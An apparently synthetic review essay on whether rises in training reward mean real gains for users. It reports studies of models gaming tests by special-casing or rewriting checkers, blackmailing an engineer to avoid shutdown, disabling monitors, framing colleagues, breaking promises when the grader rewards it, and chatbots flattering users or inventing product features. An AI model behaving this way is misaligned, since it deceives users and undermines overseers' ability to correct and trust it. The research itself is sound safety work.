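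Felizzi and Paracha tried four ways of adjusting for patients' characteristics, and all four produced similar errors. When they supplied the rates of further treatment in the new population, their estimates were almost exactly right. The simulation shows that such reversals are possible, but not how common they are.

What users do after rating a reply could matter just as much. The estimate of 0.08 for the warmer tone's direct harm may hold only if nobody else catches the uncorrected mistakes. If colleagues or other sources catch three quarters of them, the harm falls to 0.02 and the net effect becomes +0.03. Approval stays the same, because users give it before anyone checks. For cancer trials, Felizzi and Paracha recommend reporting the range of effects over all plausible patterns of later treatment. Here the range would run from −0.03 to +0.03, so the developer would need to find out how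 often people check to know whether the warmer tone helps.

A harm found in one setting may also not occur in another. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors have applied the heart-drug trial's result too broadly, to patients with conditions that the trial did not cover. Similarly, a warmer tone might harm users of a medical chatbot but not users of a language-practice app.

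When the relationship between surrogate and outcome might change for unknown reasons, Hsiao and colleagues calculate how large a change would reverse the conclusion. They start with the curves from one earlier study, generate many altered versions, and count how many would make the treatment harmful. If only large alterations do, the conclusion is fairly safe. In the linear example, clearer explanations that raised approval by 0.06 would stay beneficial unless they also directly reduced the outcome by more than 0.03. With only one earlier study, though, researchers have to judge how large an alteration is plausible.

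Reinforcement learning makes that decision harder because training can produce behaviour that wins approval in ways unlike any change the developer has tested, whereas a drug stays the same when it reaches new patients.

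## Can equal reward produce different behaviour in deployment?

The two tidying robots in the invented example earned equal reward under supervision but could behave very differently in an empty building. Experiments show how large such differences get in trained models and what determines which disposition a model ends up with.

### A moved coin and a preference for cheese

The best-known example is a game-playing agent that learned to run right instead of seeking the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports that when the coin was moved, the agent still dodged obstacles competently but usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. An agent that only runs right loses at most 2% of its reward in those training levels, so a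 small difference in reward was enough to change what the agent learned. Similarly, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level could then find it anywhere.

A small difference in reward isn't always enough to change which behaviour an agent learns. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region around the top right corner, and agents kept heading for the corner until the region was quite large. In another maze, they trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. The reward didn't favour colour over shape, so the preference must have come from the network or the way it learned.

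In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) chose the direction of such a preference in advance. They trained two copies of a small Llama model on different sets of invented documents. Both sets described an assistant with the same tastes in cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. One set attributed these tastes to a belief that things should be affordable, and the other to loyalty to America. The researchers then trained both copies on the same chats, in which an assistant expressed those tastes.

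The first copy then preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, which the chats had not covered. The second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Copies trained on the documents but not the cheese chats showed these values less, so the same chats had strengthened a different value in each copy. The copies learned by imitation, without a reward, but every example counted equally for both. Mallen would expect this result from a difference in starting odds, and Turner would expect it from a difference in what the models were computing when they learned.

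### Honest answers with suspicious reasoning

In 2025, researchers working with Turner asked whether a model could learn to cheat from examples that contained no cheating. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, programming problems with the tests in view. One test for each problem was wrong, so the model could pass them all only by special-casing. The experiment went as follows:

1. The researchers told the model to pass the tests even if it had to special-case them, and warned that it would otherwise get no reward. With this instruction it special-cased 28% of the time.
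2. They sampled ten attempts at each problem and kept only honest ones. Another language model did most of the sorting, and the researchers removed two or three cheats that it had missed. This left 146 examples.
3. They deleted the instruction from the examples and trained the model on the problems, its written reasoning and its honest solutions.
4. They tested the model on new problems of the same kind.

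The trained model special-cased significantly more often than it had before. When the instruction was left in the same training examples, a copy trained on them special-cased less. The labels were accurate and the new problems came from the same collection as the old ones, so neither a faulty grader nor an unfamiliar situation caused the rise. Training only on the honest attempts amounts to giving them a reward of 1 and cheats a reward of 0.

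The most likely explanation is the written reasoning in the examples. The model mentioned the tests in half of them, stated an intention to pass the tests in 32%, and pointed out an incorrect test in 20%. In one example, it noticed a test that gave 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0, considered working around the error, then wrote a correct function. Most of the reasoning was less suspicious. Of ten examples drawn at random, the researchers judged seven innocent, two suspicious and one borderline. But with the instruction removed, the examples still taught the model to think about passing tests without being asked.

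The researchers then trained other OpenAI models on the same examples. Special-casing rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had already special-cased often before this training. The same mechanism can produce both results, as these invented figures show.

| | Considers special-casing | Does it after considering it | Special-cases overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely cheats, before training | 10% | 50% | 5% |
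| Rarely cheats, after training | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Often cheats, before training | 90% | 50% | 45% |
| Often cheats, after training | 90% | 20% | 18% |

In both models, honest examples make cheating less likely once the model has considered it. They also make the first model consider cheating far more often, while the second already considered it nearly every time. In all the models the researchers tested, deleting the instruction led to more special-casing than leaving it in.

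This pattern across models also counts against subliminal learning as an alternative explanation. In subliminal learning, a model picks up traits from another model's output through patterns that people can't see, but the researchers expected this to work only between copies of the same starting model. Subliminal learning may still have added to the effect in GPT-4o-mini, where the effect was largest.

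The researchers did not train a model on the solutions alone, without the reasoning. Several readers asked for this test, and the researchers agreed that it would be very informative. If special-casing still increased, the written reasoning could not be the whole cause. Without this test, the experiment is much better evidence about the effect of written reasoning than about the effect of internal computation. The researchers also don't think this mechanism explains why leading models hack today, because ordinary training doesn't delete an instruction to cheat between generating an answer and learning from it.

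### Refusals with and without reasons

Anthropic used almost the same procedure to improve a model. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional scenarios that offer an AI agent an unethical way to achieve its goal, such as blackmailing an engineer who plans to shut it down. Averaged over three kinds of scenario, the model took the unethical option 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 transcripts of similar scenarios, in which the assistant always refused the unethical option, reduced the rate only to 15%.

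They then generated new transcripts with an added instruction, such as to be open about uncertainty and respect established rules. They again kept only the ones in which the assistant refused, and deleted the instruction before training. In these transcripts, the assistant discussed its ethical obligations instead of just doing its work. With the best instruction, the rate fell to about 3%. A grader that checked only whether the assistant took the unethical option would have given both sets of transcripts full marks.

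In a different set of examples, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. Three million tokens of this advice worked as well as about 85 million tokens of refusals with reasons. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. In the last step of preparing the examples, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without that step, the rate was 19%, not much better than with no training.

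The methods differed more on a broader set of automated audits. Training on the scenarios themselves did not reduce misbehaviour in these audits, while training on advice gave the best overall result. The same problem appears in a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such scenarios. Its blackmail rate was near zero, and the blackmail test could not distinguish it from Claude Opus 4.5, which was trained with the newer methods. But Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

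These results favour the view that the reasoning behind an action affects what a model learns from it. "Reasoning" here means the explanation given to the user, since the researchers had switched off the model's separate thinking. The transcripts with reasons may also have been better in other ways, because the added instructions changed the whole response.

### Asking for bad behaviour during training

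If deleting an instruction to cheat can teach a model to cheat, adding one might prevent this. Two groups reported this effect in October 2025, and both called the method inoculation prompting. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a small Qwen model on programming solutions that all hard-coded the answer to the one visible test. They added a request to each training prompt for code that worked only on that test. When they removed the request after training, the model wrote more correct solutions and fewer hard-coded ones than a model trained without it. With two of the four wordings they tried, the model also solved more problems correctly than it had before training. Unrelated instructions, such as one not to use C#, worked much less well.

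*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) shows that training on the same answers can produce different behaviour, depending on the instructions that accompany them. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on answers to maths questions that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. Without an instruction, the model learned both habits. When each example began with an instruction to speak Spanish, the model later answered in English, still often in capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model dropped the capitals but still often answered in Spanish.

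Tan and colleagues also applied the method to emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, starts to misbehave in unrelated conversations. Telling the model during training that it was a malicious, evil assistant greatly reduced the wider misbehaviour in three settings, though the model still learned the narrow fault.

Their explanation is that the instruction makes the behaviour less surprising, so training has less to change. In the simplest case, each example raises a behaviour's score in proportion to 1 minus its current probability. If the model answers in Spanish 5% of the time, the strength of a Spanish example is 0.95. If an instruction has already raised that probability to 90%, the strength is only 0.1. This would also explain the experiment with honest solutions, where deleting the instruction made the talk about tests more surprising,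 so training had more to change.

Wichers and colleagues found some support for this explanation. In four cases, requests that brought out more of the bad behaviour before training also tended to give better protection, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. But requests also protected the Qwen model against hard-coding answers even though none of them made it do so before training, which the explanation doesn't predict. Small differences in wording can also matter. Telling a model to "behave" as if a user's solution were correct reduced its later flattery much more than telling it to "respond" as if the solution were correct.

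One comparison in the honest-solutions experiment was probably weak. The researchers reported that honest examples without the instruction to cheat produced nearly as much special-casing as ordinary training on cheats alone. But the ordinary training kept that instruction, so it was itself a form of inoculation.

Tan and colleagues could bring the suppressed behaviour back fairly easily with other instructions, and a prompt that merely mentioned the security of the model's code could still trigger wider misbehaviour. In two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested, inoculation made the model more likely to behave badly on request. A developer who tested only with ordinary prompts would overestimate how much of the behaviour inoculation had removed.

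### Models that all learned to cheat

Both inoculation papers trained models by imitation. Researchers at Anthropic had reported that models that learned to hack coding tasks through reinforcement learning became more broadly misaligned. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) tried to reproduce this result with four open models at the UK AI Security Institute, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They built a programming environment with three loopholes, one of which let a model end the program early so that the tests appeared to pass.

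In one version, the prompt described the loopholes and told the models not to use them. All four models learned to use the loopholes under most training settings. In another version, the models had learned about the loopholes from invented documents, and only the two Olmo models exploited them. The researchers then tested whether the models would disable a system that monitored them or frame a colleague.

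| Model | Source of knowledge about the loopholes | Disrupts the monitor | Frames a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B | Prompt | 1% | 18% |
| Olmo 32B | Prompt | 7% | 27% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Prompt | 18% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B, run 1 | Documents | 4% | 65% |
| Olmo 7B, run 2 | Documents | 10% | 39% |
| Olmo 32B, run 1 | Documents | 9% | 25% |
| Olmo 32B, run 2 | Documents | 15% | 15% |

The prompted results come from runs without a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The remaining model, GPT-OSS 120B, also learned to hack when prompted, but its misbehaviour hardly increased.

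The two runs of Olmo 7B used the same starting model, documents and reward, and differed only in their random seed. One framed a colleague 65% of the time and the other 39%. Some of this gap could be a matter of timing, because the researchers chose by hand a point just after hacking peaked in each run. Even so, knowing that a run rewarded hacking would not have told a developer how the resulting model would treat a colleague. (The figures are also not pure effects of hacking. Olmo 7B drifted towards misbehaviour even when the researchers closed the loopholes, and the documents alone made two of the other models worse before any reinforcement learning.)

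Golechha and colleagues noticed that, with a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model, models more often worked on an honest solution in their written reasoning and then cheated anyway. They suspect this is why they saw less misbehaviour elsewhere, since cheating without reasoning about it may be closer to a memorised trick. That would fit Turner's view well, but the evidence comes from very few runs.

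They also tried inoculation, with mixed results. Olmo 7B learned to hack with all six variations of the prompt, and on the monitor and colleague tests it misbehaved most with inoculating prompts. It is still unclear whether the method works as well in reinforcement learning as in imitation.

In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, researchers gave gpt-oss-20b a character by training it to follow a short constitution with rules against causing harm, lying and gaming evaluations. They then used reinforcement learning to reward breaking those rules. On programming tasks that nobody can pass honestly, the ordinary model's hacking rate rose from 3% to 38%, and the character-trained models learned to hack too. But on a separate set of writing tasks, such as a thank-you note scored by counting words like "grateful", the character-trained models still gamed the scoring about half as often as the ordinary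 one.

Another experiment rewarded models for answering harmful requests reworded as maths problems. The ordinary model's rate of harmful answers rose from 8% to 82% in 60 training steps. The character-trained models had reached 60% by then, and caught up after another 60 steps. But their reasoning still differed. An argument that the model's rules didn't apply, for instance because a shiv was "just a small weapon", preceded 92% of their harmful answers but only 34% of the ordinary model's.

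The evidence does not show that a habit of arguing rules away spreads to other rules, such as the one about honesty, as one might expect if reward strengthens reasoning. On a test of lying, the ordinary model got worse after the training, while the character-trained models barely changed. But all the models took harmful actions more often in a separate test of their behaviour as agents, so the character did not protect them in every setting.

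Mallen's formula, which multiplies starting odds by the effect of selection, fits the overall pattern better. The reward overcame the character where it acted directly and for long enough, but the starting tendencies still affected behaviour in situations the reward didn't cover. Kutasov and colleagues expected something like this, since they don't believe their methods would stop a model from learning to hack in environments that reward hacking.

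The constitutions in *It's Just a Small Weapon* gave different reasons, or none, for the same rules, and this made little difference before or after the harmful training. That result is harder to reconcile with *Teaching Claude Why*, though reasons may matter more in the examples a model imitates than in a statement of its rules. The comparison is also fairly weak, because it used one small model and only one round of character training for each constitution.

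### Measuring whether a model follows its grader

Two models may both behave well because their grader rewards good behaviour, although only one of them would continue if the grader wanted something else. Højmark and colleagues designed their paired models, which learn opposite beliefs about the grader from invented documents, to detect this difference. They pick a feature f, such as using list comprehensions instead of ordinary loops, and calculate

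gap = (rate of f when the grader wants f and another party doesn't) − (rate of f when the other party wants f and the grader doesn't).

If the first copy uses comprehensions 90% of the time and the second 20%, the gap is 70 points in the grader's favour. A gap near zero means both parties have about equal influence, and a negative gap means the model follows the other party.

The experiment sets two parties against each other to rule out an innocent explanation. A model that learns that graders like comprehensions might assume that users like them too, and write them to please users. In early trials with only one party, the researchers found that models made inferences of this kind. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, then read that European law required comprehensions, inferred that the leadership must support the law, and wrote comprehensions.

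Models can recognise a prompt as a test, so the researchers use documents to convey the grader's preference instead of stating it in a prompt. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* gives the example of a model that decided to side with users because it thought graders would reward this, a choice that would have looked like loyalty to users.

The researchers tested the method on models whose aims they knew. They trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please the user and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party for each model. On three other sets of tasks, it wrongly suggested that the user-pleasing model slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this error to weak training of that model. This is plausible because the original model already leaned towards the grader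 and the training had moved it towards the user.

They also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks and that had learned to cheat by editing the test files. For list comprehensions, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. So although both models learned the same kind of hack, the influence of the grader's preferences grew much more in gpt-oss-120b. Redwood already had the impression that gpt-oss-120b had absorbed the training more deeply. The invented documents did not mention editing tests, which suggests that gpt-oss-120b had learned something broader than how to edit them.

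The researchers measured the rise in grader-following over OpenAI's o3 training, described earlier, by training 36 altered copies of the model at each of four stages and testing them on 14 sets of coding tasks. They converted each rate p to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), before averaging, because a rate already near 0% or 100% has little room to get closer. The rise was large on some sets of tasks and uncertain on others.

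Another test measured honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to complete its task. The table shows how often it then broke the promise.

| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

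Suppose a company's grader rewards honesty and its models know this. The company would see only the second column of percentages, where the late model looks more honest than the early one. The first column shows that most of the late model's honesty depended on what it believed about the grader. The researchers found the same pattern in a test that tempted the model to falsify a report to a regulator.

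This is the most direct evidence against treating good behaviour under a good grader as enough. The late model behaved well when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, but continuing to reward honesty works only while the model believes that someone is grading it and that the grader can recognise dishonesty.

Reading the model's reasoning would have given a different impression, because in separate tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, the early and late models mentioned the grader about equally often, in 30% to 32% of transcripts. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* reports that Anthropic researchers found internal signals in Claude Fable 5 that represented the grader. When they suppressed these signals, the model's behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training. Suppressing the signals is close to the test of influence that Mallen proposed.

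The evidence about o3 comes from only one training run and mostly short tasks, and the altered copies may differ from the original in more than their beliefs. A small gap is hard to interpret because the model may have failed to recall the documents. We also can't use the gap to distinguish a fitness-seeker from a schemer.

### An experiment that could separate the views

Most of these results fit both Turner's view and Mallen's, because the models differed in their reasoning or starting tendencies while the reward stayed about the same. The two views predict different outcomes when the reward favours one disposition and the model's history favours another. A reader of the honest-solutions experiment suggested testing this by taking the model that had learned to special-case and training it further with ordinary reinforcement learning that never rewards cheating. The current reward would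 matter more than the history if the cheating soon disappeared, and less if it persisted through a long run in which cheating often occurred and always lost reward.

The gap measurement allows a more precise version. A researcher could take correct solutions to a large set of coding tasks and write two kinds of reasoning for each, one about what the grader will check and one about what the user needs. The researcher would train several copies of a model on the solutions with each kind of reasoning, so that both groups learned the same solutions. Both groups would then get the same reinforcement learning, on tasks where satisfying the grader earns slightly more reward than serving the user.

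Mallen's view predicts that the gap in the grader's favour will grow in both groups until the groups are similar, if the models try both approaches often enough. Turner's view predicts that the groups will stay different for much longer, perhaps permanently. Each group would need many copies, because two runs of Olmo 7B with the same reward differed by 26 points in how often they framed a colleague.

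## Do gains in reward appear as gains in deployment?

Two models can earn the same reward and still behave differently towards people, as the two runs of Olmo 7B did. At the end of a training run, though, a developer usually wants to know whether users are better off now that the reward has gone up. Finding out requires measuring the outcome separately. This is easiest when a program can compute the true reward, and harder when the outcome depends on what people later do with the model's work.

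### A puzzle with two scores

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task in which both the proxy reward and the true reward are easy to compute. The model gets some numbers and a target, and has to write a calculation that reaches the target using each number once. One file holds the puzzle and another holds the program that checks the answer, and the model returns edited versions of both. The proxy reward is 1 if the returned checker accepts the returned answer. The true reward is 1 if the answer solves the original puzzle, and it is not used in training. A model can therefore get the proxy reward by rewriting the checker to accept anything, or by changing the target to a number it can reach.

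Two of eight small open models learned to cheat when trained directly with reinforcement learning. The other six got better at the puzzle, so the proxy was a good indicator of their improvement even though the loophole was available throughout.

The researchers then added a common preparatory step, in which a model first imitates a stronger one. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote about 16,000 solutions, and they kept the 15,599 that passed the check. But o4-mini sometimes cheated when it could not find an answer, and cheats also pass the check. About 1.2% of the solutions they kept, or fewer than 200, were cheats.

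After imitating these examples, the models still almost never cheated. Once reinforcement learning began, several previously honest models started cheating within 100 steps, and Qwen2.5-7B eventually cheated on 96% of the puzzles. Its true reward fell while its proxy reward rose. In the two models that had cheated without any examples, the true reward levelled off instead. Llama 3.1 8B never started cheating, for reasons that are unclear.

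The researchers also removed the cheats from the examples and repeated the training with Qwen2.5-7B. The model hardly cheated, and its true reward reached about 78%, the highest of any version they tried. So for this model, fewer than 200 examples determined whether a rising proxy reward meant better puzzle-solving or almost no puzzle-solving.

The cheating also carried over to other coding tasks. The researchers gave three of the trained models problems from HumanEval, a standard set of short programming exercises, with up to three tests visible. Among solutions that passed those tests, the share that cheated rose from 3% before any training to 38% in Qwen2.5-7B, and from 4% to 41% in a version of Qwen specialised for code. On harder problems from LeetCode, the three models cheated in 10% to 14% of solutions that passed the visible tests. Qwen2.5-7B had nearly always cheated on the puzzles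 by rewriting the checker, but on HumanEval the models wrote the expected answers into their code, so they seem to have learned a broader disposition than the original trick.

The prompts probably made cheating more likely than it would be in ordinary use, since they told the model it would be rewarded only if the tests passed. But the untrained models had the same prompts, so the prompts can't explain the increase.

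Stopping the cheating did not always restore the true reward. A strict instruction not to touch the checker stopped most of the cheating, but the true reward fell to zero. When the researchers instead reduced the reward whenever a model tampered with the files, the true reward recovered, and the largest reduction also cut cheating on HumanEval from 38% to 15%. Inoculation, which had given mixed results in the UK AI Security Institute's reinforcement learning experiments, worked fairly well here. Two Qwen models cheated almost every time while the prompt described the loophole, and hardly ever once the researchers removed the description. But inoculation held back the true reward early in training, and the true reward only partly recovered.

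### Passing tests and writing usable code

For most real programming work, nobody can compute a true reward. The closest substitute is the opinion of someone who would have to maintain the code. METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI systems, has twice compared such opinions with test results.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) evaluated an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken people 1.3 hours on average. The agent could not see the tests, so it could not special-case them, and it passed them on 38% of its attempts (give or take 19 points). METR's staff reviewed 15 of its submissions, four of which had passed, and judged that none was ready to merge into its project. All four passing submissions lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one was missing part of the main function.

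METR's estimates still suggest that submissions that passed needed less work than those that failed. It estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix one that had passed, and its figures imply about 48 minutes for one that had failed. These are rough guesses by people who do not maintain the projects, and both projects have unusually high standards.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) is a larger comparison with real maintainers. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project.) SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 past problems from open-source projects, with tests to score each fix. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 fixes by five AI models, covering 95 of the problems, and 47 human fixes that the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each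 fix. They would have merged only 68% of the human fixes, so METR divided the models' merge rates by 0.68. This assumes that maintainers would turn down good AI fixes about as often as good human ones.

After this adjustment, the merge rate was 24 percentage points lower than the test pass rate, compared with 35 points lower without it. Roughly half of the fixes that passed the tests would not have been merged. Some failed to solve the problem or broke other code, while others worked but were badly written. All of this can happen without cheating, since tests don't measure whether code is easy to read and maintain.

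Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 51 of the 95 problems and Claude Opus 4 on 60, but the maintainers accepted hardly any more of Opus 4's fixes. Most of Opus 4's improvement came from fixes that passed the tests and failed only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed on just three more problems than Opus 4, and its main advance was better-written code. A developer who looked only at test scores would have overrated Opus 4's improvement over 3.7 Sonnet and underrated Sonnet 4.5's improvement over Opus 4.

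Across all five models, the test score rose about 10 points a year faster than the adjusted merge rate. This is weak evidence that the gap is widening, because the difference is small and very uncertain among only the models that led the field at their release. METR also notes that the models had one attempt each, whereas human developers usually revise their work after comments, and that better instructions might fix many of the quality problems. The newest of the five models dates from September 2025, so the gap may be quite different now.

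### The update that users liked

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The update flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

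Before the release, the automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. But some expert testers who had spent time talking to the model said it felt slightly off. OpenAI had no evaluation that specifically measured sycophancy. It decided to trust the positive results over the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

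The account gives no figures, so we can't tell how much of the problem the thumbs-up reward caused. The failure of the A/B test is more informative. The test ran in deployment with real users, which avoided many of the problems that make training rewards unreliable. But it measured whether people liked the model, which was close to what the new reward already measured, so it couldn't detect harms that didn't affect how much people liked the model.

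OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the Sunday night and restored the previous version over the following day. It then added sycophancy tests to its release process. It said it would block a release over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when A/B tests looked good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing and let volunteers try some models early. In its first statement, OpenAI had promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction, which should help with flattery that people grow tired of but might not if they go on enjoying it.

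### Feedback after the consequences

Someone who rates a shopping assistant at the end of a conversation bases the rating partly on a guess about how the purchase will turn out. The assistant can raise its rating by making that guess more optimistic. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when users give the rating after the purchase instead.

In the simulated shop, a customer might need a television with 8K resolution, and only the chatbot can see which televisions have it. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product without the required feature scores −1. Buying a suitable product scores the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so the maximum is 1. A large language model played the customers during training.

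When the customers rated the chatbot straight after the conversation, their satisfaction rose during training while their actual results got worse and eventually fell below zero. The chatbot had learned to say that products had features they lacked. In the alternative method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, customers give a rating only after they have decided what to buy and learned whether it meets their requirement. A false claim might still persuade them to buy, but it can't change what they find out before giving the rating. With this method, satisfaction and results improved together.

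The researchers then had 200 people use one or other of two trained chatbots.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Customer's result (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

On average, people using the chatbot trained on immediate ratings did worse than if they had bought nothing. In an A/B test that ended with the conversation, the chatbots would still have looked about equally good.

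The experiment covered only ten shopping scenarios with prepared replies, and whether a purchase was suitable depended on a single fact. The consequences of advice about a career or an illness are much harder to simulate. The method removes the incentive to exaggerate even if the simulation is somewhat inaccurate, but a bad simulation could still reward bad advice.

### Checking a cheap score against a costly one

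Measuring outcomes for every version of a model would be too expensive, so developers often use a cheap score for most answers and a better measure for a few. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, turned this into a procedure with a check for when the cheap score stops working:

1. Several systems answer the same prompts, and a cheap language model scores all the answers.
2. A more reliable and costly judge scores a small random sample of answers from one of the systems.
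3. The developer uses this sample to fit a curve that converts a cheap score into the costly score that usually goes with it. The curve can allow for the length of the answer, because cheap judges tend to favour long ones.
4. The costly judge scores a small sample, typically 50 to 200 answers, from each of the other systems. The developer then calculates the average of (costly score − the curve's prediction), which should be close to zero.
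5. If it is, the developer uses the curve to estimate that system's average quality from all of its cheap scores. If not, the developer fits a new curve for that system or declines to give a figure.

Landesberg and Narayan tried this on 4,961 prompts that people had sent to chatbots. They fitted the curve to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and it transferred well to three other systems: the same model run again with a different random seed, the same model with different instructions, and a larger Llama model. It failed for a system designed to give confusing, low-quality answers, overestimating that system's quality by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, the researchers report that this error did not change the system's rank.

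All five systems had answered the same prompts, so the failure came from the kind of answers that the system gave.

Calibration improved the estimates of each system's value much more than it improved the rankings. Raw scores ranked 91% of pairs of systems correctly, compared with 94% after calibration. But the 95% confidence intervals from raw scores missed the true value in all 50 repetitions, while those from the best calibrated method contained it about 95% of the time.

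The costly judge was GPT-5, so the experiment shows only that one model's scores can predict another's. A developer could replace the judge with a deployment outcome, such as whether users solved their problem, but would need outcome data for every new system, as the formal conditions on surrogates also require. Small samples can also miss important errors. In the invented example of the warmer chatbot, a developer would detect the 8-point error only about 60% of the time with 200 users and about 20% with 50.

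### Predicting live experiments

At Meta, researchers have tested a calibrated score against what real users did. Li, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, divide the problem into three links, each of which has to hold:

- The behaviour that the score predicts has to be related to the outcome that the company cares about.
- The score has to respond to real differences between the assistants' answers.
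- The test prompts, and the way the developer combines the scores, have to preserve the differences that appear in live use.

In their system, a classifier estimates how likely a user is to come back within six hours of a conversation. It scores each new version's answers to 4,832 fixed prompts. A formula fitted to past experiments then uses the change in this score and three other facts known before launch to predict how engagement will change over a week. One of these facts is whether the new model's capability tier is higher than, lower than or the same as the old one's.

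Without changing the formula, the researchers applied it to 113 comparisons from eight later experiments. The table shows how often the raw score and the formula each predicted a clear change in engagement, and how often the live experiment found a clear change in the same direction. In the remaining cases, the experiment found no clear change.

| Models compared | Method | Changes predicted | Right direction | Wrong direction |
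|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different tiers (35 comparisons) | Raw score | 32 | 1 | 31 |
| | Formula | 33 | 33 | 0 |
| Same tier (78 comparisons) | Raw score | 40 | 23 | 0 |
| | Formula | 42 | 25 | 0 |

Between tiers, raw score and engagement almost always moved in opposite directions, and a developer who knew only the raw score could not have known this. The formula avoided the resulting mistakes because it took the tiers into account. In an earlier set of experiments, removing the tiers from the formula brought the mistakes back.

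Within a tier, the formula was not clearly better than the raw score. Comparisons within a tier are more relevant to a training run, since successive versions from one run would normally belong to the same tier. The raw score was of some use in these comparisons. It never predicted a change in the wrong direction, and 23 of the 40 changes it predicted appeared in the live experiment. But Meta had not trained these models to raise the score, and the ten chatbots in the Love study had not been trained to do so either.

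The researchers made every prediction before the corresponding experiment began, but decided to separate the results by tier only after seeing them. They recommend using the formula to choose which versions to test on users, and still using randomised experiments to decide what to release. They also stress that engagement is not the same as welfare.

### Switching one behaviour on and off

These comparisons are mostly between whole models, as are Meta's live tests of its chatbots. To measure one behaviour's effect on users, a developer would have to vary only that behaviour.

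Suppose a company finds that its coding agent special-cases 6% of users' tasks. It could randomly assign half of its users to a version with a filter that detects special-casing and makes the agent try again without it, while the other half keep the current agent. Running the training tests on both groups' code would then let the company compare the behaviour's effect on reward with its effect on users.

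The company should choose the main outcome before the experiment starts, for example whether the code still works in the user's project after 90 days. If it looked at 20 unrelated outcomes afterwards, and the filter had no effect on any of them, there would still be a 64% chance of at least one appearing statistically significant at the 5% level. The main outcome also has to be able to reveal the suspected harm, and OpenAI's A/B test did not include an outcome that could.

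The follow-up has to last long enough for faults to appear, because special-cased code may work for weeks before it fails. The company should also count everyone it assigned, including people who stop using the agent, because those with broken code may be the most likely to leave.

In the earlier invented example, special-casing a task lowers the chance of working code by 35 percentage points, but the filter would improve the average over all tasks by only about 2 points. Detecting that improvement reliably would take roughly 8,500 users in each group, if each contributed one task. Randomising at the moment when the agent is about to special-case would require a much smaller sample, because every case would be informative. About 20 cases in each group would be enough to detect a 35-point effect, or about 430 if the agent special-cases only on hard tasks and the effect is 5 points. However,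 this design could miss slower effects, such as users gradually learning to distrust the agent.

Time is a major constraint on deployment experiments. Li and colleagues explain that at Meta even a seven-day experiment competes for a limited number of places. A 90-day experiment would occupy its users for about thirteen times as long, and the company might have replaced the model before the results arrived. Experiments this long therefore make most sense for behaviours likely to persist from one model to the next.

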